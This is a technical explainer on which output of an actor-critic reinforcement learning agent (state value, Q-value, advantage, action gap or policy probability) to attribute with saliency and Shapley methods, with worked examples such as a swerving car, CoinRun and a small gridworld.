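# Which output to attribute in actor-critic agents: state value, Q-value or advantage

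## Actor-critic agents, their outputs, and what attribution computes

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. An actor-critic agent has two learned parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Both are usually neural networks, whose outputs come with no explanation.

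Feature attribution is one attempt to explain what a network computes. It takes a single number from the network and divides it among the inputs, so that each pixel, board square or sensor reading gets a score for its share. Over pixels or board squares, the scores form an image called a saliency map. For an image classifier, the fairly obvious number to explain is the score of the highest-scoring class. An actor-critic agent computes several numbers that could be explained at every step. Some of them have no influence on its next action, and their maps can highlight different parts of the same screen.

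### From rewards to V, Q and A

A state s is the situation the agent observes at one moment, written as a list of features. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with a corridor of three squares and a reward of 1 for stepping into the goal at the end. With γ = 0.9, the value of heading straight for the goal is 1 from the nearest square, 0.9 from the next and 0.81 from the farthest. With γ = 0, only the nearest square has a nonzero value, and with γ = 1, all three squares have a value of 1.

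Three expected returns follow, all of them relative to a given policy:

- The state value, V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], is the return to expect from s when the policy picks every action.
- The Q-value, Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], is the return to expect after taking a in s and leaving every later choice to the policy.
- The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better a is than the policy's average choice in s.

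The state value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a). Subtracting V(s) from both sides shows that the advantages, weighted the same way, average to zero in every state, Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a) = 0. Suppose a policy picks one action with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.25, and their Q-values are 10 and 6. Then V is 9, the advantages are +1 and −3, and 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. If a policy always picks the same action in a state, that action's advantage is therefore zero, even when it is the best action available.

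The true values of V, Q and A depend on the policy and the environment. The critic only approximates them, so an attribution computed on the critic explains that approximation, including its errors.

### How the critic trains the actor

Training alternates between collecting experience and correcting the networks. The agent plays for a while, sampling actions from the actor's current probabilities, and the program records the states, actions and rewards. For each recorded step it adds up the return that followed and subtracts the critic's estimate V(sₜ), which in this role goes by the name of baseline. The actor's parameters θ then change by

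θ ← θ + η (Gₜ − V(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

where η is a small step size. The gradient on the right points towards parameters that make the recorded action likelier, and the difference in front of it sets the sign and size of the step. A return above the critic's estimate makes the action more probable; a return below it makes the action less probable. Meanwhile a second update moves V(sₜ) closer to the return that the agent really got.

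Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage. In one state the critic's estimate is 4.2. Flying to a hotspot of users who need fast, reliable connections brings a return of 6.8, staying put brings 4.0, and flying towards the charging station brings 2.7. All three returns are positive, so an update that used them directly would reinforce all three actions. Subtracting the critic's estimate as a baseline gives +2.6, −0.2 and −1.5, so the update reinforces only the first action.

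Subtracting V(s) makes individual updates vary much less, so the actor needs fewer samples to improve. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Because the baseline is the same for every action in a state, its total contribution to the expected gradient is V(s) times the gradient of Σₐ π(a|s), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

Many agents replace the full return with a shorter estimate, the reward just received plus the critic's value for the next state. The difference becomes rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which Murphy describes as a single-sample approximation to the advantage. "Advantage actor-critic" algorithms are named after this quantity, and A3C is the version in which many copies of the agent play and send in updates asynchronously. The shorter estimate is less noisy, but it makes the actor depend on the critic being roughly right. Bista warns that a critic with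 systematic errors can train the wrong behaviour quite efficiently. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) computes its advantages similarly, but blends estimates over several time spans. It then removes the incentive to move an action's probability beyond a set ratio of its old probability in one round of updates.

The advantage in this loop is computed from recorded rewards and outputs of V, so it exists only for actions the agent took. A PPO agent has no output that gives A(s,a) for actions it didn't take, which makes those actions awkward to explain.

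### What remains when training ends

A standard PPO or A3C agent chooses actions using only its actor, so deleting the critic's value output would not change its behaviour. The actor maps the observation to action probabilities, and the program samples an action or takes the most likely one.

Even during training, the critic can have limited influence on the actor. *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (2026), a particle-physics paper that trains a small actor-critic agent, explains that when the two are separate networks, the critic's loss contributes nothing directly to the actor's gradient, and the critic affects the actor only through the baseline. Other agents use a shared trunk, a set of layers that feed both outputs. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compares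 the two designs.

Some systems can use the critic only in training, because it needs inputs that are unavailable at deployment. *EVOL* (2026) presents an agent that recommends an order of study to students. Its critic receives a simulated student's changing mastery of each topic. No tutoring system could observe this in advance, so the deployed agent produces the whole study path from the actor alone.

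In some agents the critic helps choose actions during deployment, so it is worth checking for this before dismissing a critic as irrelevant. In one deployment mode of the robot-manipulation system in *DexWAC* (2026), the actor proposes 32 candidate movements and the robot executes the one with the highest Q-value from the critic. An attribution of Q then explains part of the robot's decision.

The table covers the agents readers are most likely to encounter. SAC stands for soft actor-critic, DDPG for deep deterministic policy gradient, and DQN for deep Q-network.

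| Agent | Policy output | Value output | What selects the action after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, A3C | Action probabilities | V(s) | The actor |
| SAC | Probability distribution, usually over continuous actions | Q(s,a) for an action supplied as input | The actor |
| DDPG | One action, without randomness | Q(s,a) for an action supplied as input | The actor |
| DQN | None | Q(s,a) for every action | The highest Q-value |
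| Dueling DQN | None | Q(s,a) for every action, built from a state-value stream and an advantage stream | The highest Q-value |

DQN has no actor, so it is not an actor-critic agent, but it belongs in the comparison because it chooses actions using its Q-values. The critics of SAC and DDPG affect actions less directly than DQN's Q-values do, but more directly than a baseline does. They do not select the action in the standard deployed agent, but they shape the actor during training. In DDPG, for example, training shifts the actor's chosen action in the direction that raises the critic's Q-value.

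These critics take the action as an input, so attributing Q(s,a) requires either holding the action fixed or attributing part of the Q-value to it. SAC's Q-value also includes a bonus for keeping the policy random, so it is not quite the expected reward defined above.

### Three ways to divide one number among the inputs

Attribution starts from a function f that maps the input x to one number. For an agent, f might be V(s), Q(s,a) for a specific action, or the probability of that action. The methods below work the same way regardless of what the number means.

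But the methods disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things.

The most local attribution method is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount. It takes one backward pass through the network, and for images it gives the oldest kind of saliency map. Its weakness is that it can miss a feature's effect when the output saturates. For example, if f(x) = min(x, 1), the gradient at x = 3 is zero, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from another input to x, usually in 20 to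 300 steps.

Perturbation makes a larger change to the input by replacing feature i, then runs the network again and records the difference in the output. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) treats this as a general family of methods that measure a feature's importance by the drop in output when its value changes. These methods need no access to the network's internals. But changing one feature at a time misstates importance when features carry overlapping information.

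*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example. A self-driving car reaches a junction where a sign gives the direction and distance to its destination. The car turns right if it can read either item, and picks a turn at random if it can read neither. It still turns right when only one item is hidden, so perturbing one feature at a time gives both features a score of zero, although together they raise the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1.

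Shapley values deal with such overlaps by averaging over every possible context. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are known, and let n be the number of features. Feature i receives

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The second bracket is what i adds once S is known. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when all features arrive in random order.

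Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties have a majority and no single party does, so the second party to join a coalition always gives it a majority. Each party joins second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. For the car at the junction, the same averaging gives direction and distance 0.25 each. For a car that reads only the direction, it gives direction 0.5 and distance 0.

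This is the only formula that satisfies four axioms. Two are mild: features that always contribute equally get equal scores, and a feature that never contributes gets zero. The other two matter more when the outputs are value functions.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features). Nothing is left over, so each score is in the units of the output, whether expected reward or probability.
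- Linearity: φᵢ(αu + βv) = α φᵢ(u) + β φᵢ(v) for any two outputs u and v and any fixed numbers α and β. An advantage is a difference between two value functions, and linearity is what connects its attribution to theirs.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the formula runs over all 2ⁿ sets of n features, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sets for the 64 squares of a chessboard. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at around 20 features. Beyond that, a common approach is to sample random orders of the features and average the results, which gives an estimate whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) instead trains another network to output approximate Shapley values directly, for both action probabilities and predicted returns. Repeated explanations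 then take little computation, but their accuracy depends on how well that network has learned the approximation.

### The reference input

Perturbation methods and Shapley values both need a way to treat feature i as unknown. A network built for 64 squares cannot run on 63, so the missing square needs a substitute. This substitute is called the reference input, and the choice of it can determine the result.

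Sarpong and Commey show this with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give each feature ½. With the reference (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its reference. Both results are correct, but they explain different comparisons, so a reader can't tell which comparison an attribution map explains unless the reference is reported.

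A fixed reference such as an all-black screen is easy to use but often poor, because black pixels may mean something in the game. Another option is to draw replacements from real data. Marginal replacement draws the missing features while ignoring the known ones, and conditional replacement draws only values consistent with them. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two features are correlated, marginal replacement gives x₂ no credit because f doesn't depend on it, while conditional replacement gives x₂ credit because it helps predict x₁.

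Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional replacement is better. Marginal replacement tracks what the network computes, but it can create impossible inputs, such as a screen that shows the ball in two places, and the network's output on such inputs may be close to arbitrary. Conditional replacement keeps inputs plausible but can credit a feature that the network ignores.

An agent's policy determines which states it sees, so the source of the replacement data also matters. Beechey and colleagues draw the data from the states the agent visits under its own policy, weighted by how often it visits them. With that choice, retraining the actor can change a critic's attribution even if the critic's weights stay the same.

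## Choosing the output that answers the question

A feature's score depends as much on which output the attribution divides up as on the reference input. Papers often leave that output vague. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, repeat a warning from the wider field of explainable AI that researchers routinely propose explanation methods without defining what they explain. Saliency maps are an example. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe them as explaining an agent's action by highlighting the parts of the state that contributed to it. But according to *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), the methods behind these maps measure changes in Q-values, state values or action probabilities. A state value doesn't refer to any one action, so a map of it can't explain why the agent chose a particular action.

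| Question | Output to attribute | Meaning of a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this state look good? | State value, V(s) | The feature raises the return expected under the current policy |
| What return should this action bring? | Q-value, Q(s,a) | The feature raises the return expected after a |
| Why this action rather than the policy's usual choice? | Advantage, A(s,a) | The feature raises a relative to the policy's average |
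| Why this action rather than that one? | Action gap, Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) | The feature raises a relative to b |
| What made the agent act this way? | The policy's probability of a | The feature makes the agent likelier to take a |

V, Q, the advantage and the action gap are all amounts of expected reward, so their attributions explain the critic's assessment. Only the policy's output describes what the agent does. Beechey and colleagues reflect this difference by separating behaviour, outcomes and predictions. DQN agents are an exception because they prefer action a to action b exactly when the action gap between them is positive, so the gap also explains their behaviour.

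### Why the attributions of V and A add up to the attribution of Q

By definition, Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a). Each feature's attribution for Q is therefore the sum of its attributions for V and A, as long as all three are computed with the same rule for removing features.

Fix an action a and a removal rule, meaning a way to fill in the features that count as unknown. For any output f, let v_f(S) be the average of f over the filled-in inputs when only the features in S are known. The rule produces the same filled-in inputs for every output, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. So for every set S,

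v_Q(S) = v_V(S) + v_A(S).

Because Shapley values are linear in v, it follows that

φᵢ(Q) = φᵢ(V) + φᵢ(A).

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and simple perturbation are also linear, so the sum holds for their signed scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, lists linearity among the axioms an attribution method should satisfy.

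Anyone with two of the three maps can get the third by adding or subtracting. If all three are computed separately and don't add up, either a setting differed between runs or the sampling error is large. The arithmetic also relies on the value map and the advantage using the same V, because a critic's value output and an average of Q-values from another network are different functions, even if both estimate the same return.

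### A car that can swerve

Suppose a car can drive straight or swerve. Feature x is a bonus further down the road, which the car collects either way, and feature y is an obstacle in its lane. The Q-values are

Q(straight) = 2 + 6x − 4y

Q(swerve) = 1 + 6x.

The reference input is an empty road, x = y = 0, where driving straight is slightly better. In the state we want to explain, x = y = 1, the Q-values are 4 for driving straight and 7 for swerving. If the policy chooses each action half the time in every state, then V = 1.5 + 6x − 2y and A(swerve) = −0.5 + 2y.

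Every output here is linear in x and y, so Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and removing one feature at a time all give the same credits. Any difference between the rows below therefore comes from the choice of output.

| Output | Empty road | This state | Credit to bonus | Credit to obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(swerve) | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| V | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6 | −2 |
| A(swerve) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
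| Q(swerve) − Q(straight) | −1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The credits for V and A(swerve) add up to the credits for Q(swerve): 6 + 0 = 6 for the bonus and −2 + 2 = 0 for the obstacle.

The attribution of Q(swerve) assigns nothing to the obstacle, the only feature that makes swerving the better choice. This is correct, because the obstacle lowers the return from driving straight and doesn't change the return from swerving. But someone who wanted to know why the car should swerve would conclude from this map that the bonus was the reason, even though the car would have collected it anyway. An action often becomes the best one because the alternatives got worse, which doesn't change its own Q-value. SARFA, a saliency method for game-playing agents, is designed to correct for this by giving more weight to features that affect the chosen action's Q-value more than the Q-values of the other actions.

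The Q-value includes rewards the agent will collect whatever it does now, and in a long task these can make up most of it. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the agent moves up for a reward of 1 or down for a reward of 0 at each step, and the next state is the same either way. The Q-value of moving up is 1 plus the discounted rewards the agent expects later, so it depends on how the agent will behave at every later step. The advantage of moving up is 1 minus the current probability of moving up, so it doesn't depend on later behaviour. Pan and colleagues also tracked both quantities while a PPO agent learned a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, and the advantage changed less than the Q-value from one policy update to the next. A Q-value map may therefore change during training because the agent's later behaviour changed,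 even if the comparison between its present options did not.

The difference between V and A also shows up in trained networks. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) presents gradient maps for both streams of a dueling agent playing Enduro, an Atari racing game. The value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map showed little activity on an open road and much more when a car was immediately ahead. The maps come from two hand-picked moments in one game, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure how common it is.

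### What breaks the sum

The identity requires signed scores, but many maps discard the sign. The obstacle's signed score for Q(swerve) is 0 because its scores for V and A(swerve) cancel. If the map shows absolute values, those two scores are both 2, so they no longer sum to 0. Squaring also breaks the identity, because both scores become 4.

Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer, has a similar problem because its formula, which Sarpong and Commey reproduce, sets negative totals to zero. Clipping the car's credits this way would erase the obstacle from the map of V, as though it had no effect on the state's value. Scaling each map to its own maximum also stops the maps from adding up, because equally bright squares in different maps then represent different amounts of reward. Using a single scale for all the maps avoids this.

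A mismatch in the reference input is harder to notice. Suppose someone computes the map of Q(swerve) against an empty road, but the map of V against a road with the obstacle already on it. The obstacle then matches its reference in the map of V, so it gets no credit there, and the credits for V are (6, 0). Those for Q(swerve) are also (6, 0). Subtracting them gives an advantage map of zeros, although A(swerve) depends only on the obstacle. Sarpong and Commey advise holding the reference and the removal rule constant when comparing attribution methods, and this applies equally to comparing outputs.

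### The policy's average or a named alternative

The advantage and the action gap both remove the bonus from the explanation, but they compare swerving with different things. Pan and colleagues derive the advantage from the usual definition of a causal effect, the outcome of one treatment minus the outcome of another. With more than two actions, it isn't obvious which outcome to subtract. They subtract what would normally have happened, which for an agent is the policy's average outcome, and this gives Q − V.

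Written out, the advantage is an average of action gaps, weighted by the policy:

A(s,a) = Σ_b π(b|s) [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)].

This averaging can combine explanations that are better kept separate. For example, the car could have a third action, braking, with Q(brake) = 1 + 2x because a car that brakes gets only part of the bonus. The gap between swerving and braking is 4x, so all 4 units of credit go to the bonus. The gap between swerving and driving straight is 4y − 1, so all 4 units go to the obstacle. If the policy picks each of the three actions a third of the time, attributing the advantage of swerving gives each feature 4/3 units, which is a correct average but doesn't explain either comparison.

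Rachum and colleagues take this idea from philosophy and psychology, where a good explanation usually shows why one thing happened rather than another. Oxygen is a poor explanation for a barn fire because the barns that didn't burn had oxygen too. Similarly, the bonus is a poor explanation for the car's choice between swerving and driving straight because both options have it. If the choice is between swerving and braking, however, the bonus is the whole explanation.

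The action gap is the better output when the person asking has an alternative action in mind. If they don't, the runner-up is a reasonable default and matches the standard definition of the action gap. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) uses that definition, which is the best Q-value minus the second best. The alternative has to stay the same while features are removed, because otherwise the runner-up may change partway through and the scores will mix several comparisons. The advantage makes more sense when there are too many actions to name one alternative, or when the question is about how an action differs from the agent's usual behavior.

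The size of the gap also matters. Bellemare and colleagues describe an agent that can either abstain or eat cake and risk landing in a bad state. Abstaining is better by a tiny amount ε, so an error of ε in the estimated Q-values is enough to make the agent choose the cake. If a critic's typical error is larger than the gap, an attribution of that gap may mostly explain the error.

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, also explain action gaps, but they divide the gap among predictions about the future instead of input features. Their agent computes its Q-values from predictions such as how much a lunar lander will use its engines and whether it will land safely. They use Integrated Gradients to divide Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) among the differences between the two actions' predictions, with the rejected action's predictions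 as the reference. These contributions add up to the gap itself, which for the car would be 3. Attributions to input features add up to the gap minus its value at the reference input, which for the car is 3 − (−1) = 4. Readers who expect these scores to sum to the gap will be puzzled unless the map also shows the gap at the reference input.

To keep explanations short, Lin and colleagues show only the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. If the negative contributions total 4 and the positive ones are 5, 3 and 1, the explanation includes only the 5.

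*Why the Agent Made that Decision* contrasts actions differently, by training a network to generate saliency maps and treating the maps for the chosen action and another action as a pair that should differ. This risks making the maps differ even where both actions depend on the same features, as swerving and driving straight both depend on the bonus. Subtracting one action's Q-value from the other's removes exactly what they share.

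Contrast doesn't always help the reader, though. In the user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, and the complete ones were never worse, at least when they were a reasonable size. That study tested explanations of policies, so its results may not apply to saliency maps. Still, when there are only a few features, it is easy to show the attribution of each action's Q-value next to that of the gap between them.

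### When the agent always takes the best action

A greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, so V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a). The chosen action's advantage is therefore 0, as it is under any deterministic policy, whether the choice was close or obvious.

For the car with its original two actions, V becomes 6x + max(2 − 4y, 1), and A(swerve) becomes min(0, 4y − 1). Here y varies continuously and is the share of the lane that the obstacle blocks. The advantage of swerving rises from −1 on an empty road to 0 at y = 0.25, where the two actions tie, and stays at 0 for larger y. At y = 1 its gradient is zero for both features, so a gradient map of the advantage is blank. The gradient of V is (6, 0), the same as that of Q(swerve), so their gradient maps are identical and neither shows the obstacle.

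This is the saturation problem again. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) treats such a zero as a violation of the sensitivity axiom. The axiom requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Completely removing the obstacle avoids the problem, because A(swerve) falls from 0 to −1 and the obstacle gets a credit of 1. Integrated Gradients also gives 1, since the slope is 4 over the first quarter of the path and 0 over the rest.

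The program has to keep computing the advantage of swerving after it removes the obstacle. If it picks the best action again, it will switch to driving straight, whose advantage on an empty road is also 0, and the obstacle's credit will be 0 − 0 = 0.

Even the correct credit of 1 is only part of the obstacle's effect. Swerving was worse than driving straight by 1 on the empty road, and now it is better by 3. The advantage of swerving stops rising once the two actions are equally good, so it leaves out the last 3. The action gap is 4y − 1 throughout, so attributing it gives the obstacle the full 4, and its gradient is also 4. The action gap is therefore the better output for a greedy agent. It also answers what Gajcin and Dusparic call a counterfactual question, which is how the state would have to change for the agent to decide differently. The gap reaches zero at y = 0.25, so the car would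 drive straight if the obstacle blocked less than a quarter of the lane.

DQN agents have this problem whenever they act greedily, and so do DDPG agents, whose actor always gives the same action in the same state. A PPO agent whose actor has become nearly certain comes close to it. Wang and colleagues' dueling network mostly avoids the problem by subtracting the plain average of the advantages over all actions. They also considered subtracting the largest advantage, which would have fixed the chosen action's advantage at 0, but they used the average in all their reported experiments because it made training more stable. After this subtraction, the advantage stream compares an action with an even mix of all the actions. For the car, this gives the credits of the 50/50 policy, (0, 2), even if the agent is greedy.

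### When a feature changes the policy but not the returns

Suppose the car that swerves half the time has learned to swerve when there is a cone at the roadside. The cone raises the probability of swerving from 50% to 90% and has no effect on either Q-value. With the bonus and the obstacle present, V rises from 5.5 to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7, and the advantage of swerving falls from 1.5 to 0.3.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, gives a formula that explains the drop. If the agent's representation of the state keeps everything that matters for rewards and transitions, then

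A(s,a) = (1 − π(a|s)) × [Q(s,a) − the policy-weighted average Q-value of the other actions].

The bracket is 7 − 4 = 3 with or without the cone, but the cone lowers the factor in front from 0.5 to 0.1. Suau argues that this factor helps in training because it reduces the updates for actions the agent already takes often, which makes the agent less likely to pick up accidental correlations. In an attribution, though, the factor gives the cone a negative score for the advantage of swerving, even though the cone makes the agent swerve.

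The next table gives the credits for removing one feature from the full state. The obstacle columns exclude the cone, and the cone column uses the policy that moves from 50% to 90%.

| Output | Obstacle, 50/50 policy | Obstacle, greedy policy | Cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | −2 | −1 | +1.2 |
| Q(swerve) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A(swerve) | +2 | +1 | −1.2 |
| Q(swerve) − Q(straight) | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Probability of swerving | 0 | +1 | +0.4 |

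Attributing the gap gives the obstacle the same credit under both policies and gives the cone none, so the gap is the output to use when comparing the merits of the two actions. This holds as long as the Q-values stay the same. In a real agent, they also depend on the policy's later actions, so retraining can change the gap.

When the cone and the obstacle both count as features, their effects on the advantage interact. The Shapley values for A(swerve) are −0.4 for the cone and 1.2 for the obstacle, because the cone shrinks the difference between the actions, whichever is better. On an empty road, where swerving is the worse choice, the cone raises the advantage of swerving from −0.5 to −0.1. Part of an advantage score can therefore reflect how sure the policy is, so reports of an advantage score should include the action's probability.

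### Attributing the policy's own output

The policy is the output to attribute when the question is what made the agent act. The advantage can't replace it, as the 50/50 car shows. The obstacle gets a credit of 2 for the advantage of swerving, but it had no influence on what the car did because the policy doesn't depend on it. A positive advantage score means that a feature raises the critic's estimate of the action's advantage, whether or not the actor responds to that feature.

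*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) is an early example of attributing the policy alone. It explains the actor's output in an A3C agent and leaves explanations of the critic to future work. In a recent example, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reduces Atari screens to 16 learned features and calculates how much each one contributes to the policy's decision.

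In one of their results, all the scores in the game Ms. Pac-Man were close to zero for an agent trained with A2C, the synchronous relative of A3C. The agent took the same action throughout the recorded episodes. Filling in missing features from other visited states couldn't change it, which left no difference to divide among the features. The scores correctly show that no feature affected the action within those states, but they don't measure whether the action was good. Assessing that would require attributing an action gap.

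A nearly certain policy also causes problems for gradients. Policies with a fixed list of actions usually compute a score, called a logit, for each action and convert the logits into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient of an action's probability with respect to its own logit is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only about 0.01 at 99%. An important feature can therefore have a small gradient because the agent is confident. The log-odds, log π(a|s) − log π(b|s), avoid this because they equal the difference between the two logits. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels, much as V cancels in the action gap. The cone raises the log-odds of swerving from 0 to log 9, about 2.2. Rachum and colleagues propose the plain difference in probabilities, which is easier to read but changes little when the policy is nearly certain.

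For continuous actions such as steering angles, the probability of any exact action is generally zero, so Beechey and colleagues attribute the average action instead. The scores are then in degrees of steering or units of force. Averaging doesn't work for actions that are numbered arbitrarily. If 1 means left, 2 means fire and 3 means right, an average of 2 could come from an agent that never fires. For these agents, it is better to attribute the probability of one specific action.

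Some questions about behaviour concern a pattern across many decisions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that answers 10% of requests with the same song. Each choice may be fine on its own, and only the pattern needs explaining. They suggest defining the pattern as a number computed from the policy, such as the average probability that a car doesn't slow down, taken over a fixed set of situations in which it is close to the car ahead. They haven't tested attributions of such numbers, but linearity makes the calculation simple. If the features mean the same thing in every situation, a feature's score for the average is the average of its scores in the individual situations.

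## Attributing the state value: why a state looks good

The state value is the simplest of these outputs to attribute, because it is one number per state and requires no choice of action. Beechey and colleagues list several groups that have applied SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, to the value functions of agents that control traffic lights or respond to emergencies in power grids. But a map of the state value explains only a forecast of future reward, and readers can easily assume it explains more.

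### Good news and bad news in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied a PPO agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must get past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The coin is the only reward, so V is close to the probability that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for the time it takes (γ = 0.999 per step).

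They attributed V to the activations of a hidden layer instead of to pixels. Write V(x) = F(A(x)), where A(x) stands for the activations of the third of five convolutional layers and F for the rest of the network. Integrated Gradients then follows a straight line from zero activation to A(x),

φ(x) = A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

and gives a separate score to every position and channel. The scores add up to V(x) − F(0). Because F(0) was of the same order as the average value, zero activation was a sensible reference. To make thousands of scores readable, Hilton and colleagues combined the layer's 32 channels into a handful of features, many of which respond to one kind of object, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. They call positive scores "good news" and negative scores "bad news".

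The maps helped the researchers find mistakes in the critic. They searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than V had predicted, and checked the attribution there. Once, V jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time, V dropped from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. The maps correctly showed which features changed V, but those features had no effect on the reward, and the errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

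The sign of a score can also be misleading. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive score at one position and a negative score right next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect this happens because features in the game are correlated. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end of the level should raise V by 2 percentage points, the network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The predictions are about the same either way, so training does little to favor one solution over the other. The wall's score would be positive in the first network and negative in the second, although the wall gives no reward in either.

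A high score therefore supports only the claim that the feature raises the critic's prediction compared with the reference. Even a high score for the coin doesn't show that the agent is trying to reach it, since some CoinRun agents run to the end of the level wherever the coin is.

To test whether the features affected behaviour, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. After a similar edit for left-moving enemies, failures caused by those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%.

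The edits, not the value maps, are good evidence that the policy uses these features. The agent has a shared trunk, so each edit removed the feature from the policy's input as well as the critic's. If the actor and critic had been separate networks, the same edit to the critic would have changed V without changing any actions. The maps were also incomplete. Making buzzsaws invisible in the game itself raised failures to 32.20%, so the edit produced only about two-fifths of the full effect, and the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

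### Why a value attribution doesn't explain performance

V is an expected return, so it seems natural to read its attribution as an explanation of how well the agent performs. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that this is a mistake. Their argument concerns what happens when features are hidden. To calculate Shapley values for V, they average the critic's output over the states that match the known features,

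v(S) = Σ p(s′ | s_S) V(s′),

where s_S is the known part of the state and p is the probability that the agent is in s′ given that part. Each V(s′) in this sum is the return of the original policy, which sees every feature. An agent that really couldn't see a feature might act differently and collect a different return, but the formula holds its policy fixed. The scores describe how much each feature would help an observer with partial information predict the return of an agent with full information.

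The paper illustrates this with a small grid called Gridworld-A. States 1 and 2 form the bottom row, states 3 and 4 form the top row, and the goal is one step north of the top row. Each move costs 1, reaching the goal earns 10, and there is no discounting. Moving north is best in every state and brings a return of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row. The agent visits all four states equally often, so the predictions for state 1 are:

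| Known coordinates | States that match | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 |
| x | 1, 3 | 8.5 |
| y | 1, 2 | 8 |
| x and y | 1 | 8 |

Learning y lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not x is known, so y gets a Shapley value of −0.5 and x gets 0. The −0.5 correctly describes y's effect on the prediction, because being in the bottom row means being farther from the goal, but it would be wrong to read it as y's effect on performance. Hiding y would not change the agent's return, because the agent moves north in every state anyway and would still collect 8.

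These scores are the same for V and for the Q-value of moving north, because the agent always moves north. The action gap is a better output to attribute here. If a move into the edge of the grid gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent in place, the return from moving north is exactly 1 higher than the return from moving east in all four states, so both coordinates get a score of 0. The y-coordinate changes the return from both actions by the same amount, as the bonus does in the car example.

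The opposite error occurs in tic-tac-toe, where a value attribution gives no credit to important features. An agent playing X faces an opponent that never makes a mistake. A loss is worth -1 and a draw 0, so an optimal agent draws every game and V is always 0. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. Hiding any of the nine squares leaves the prediction at 0, so every square gets a score of 0, including the two with the opponent's marks.

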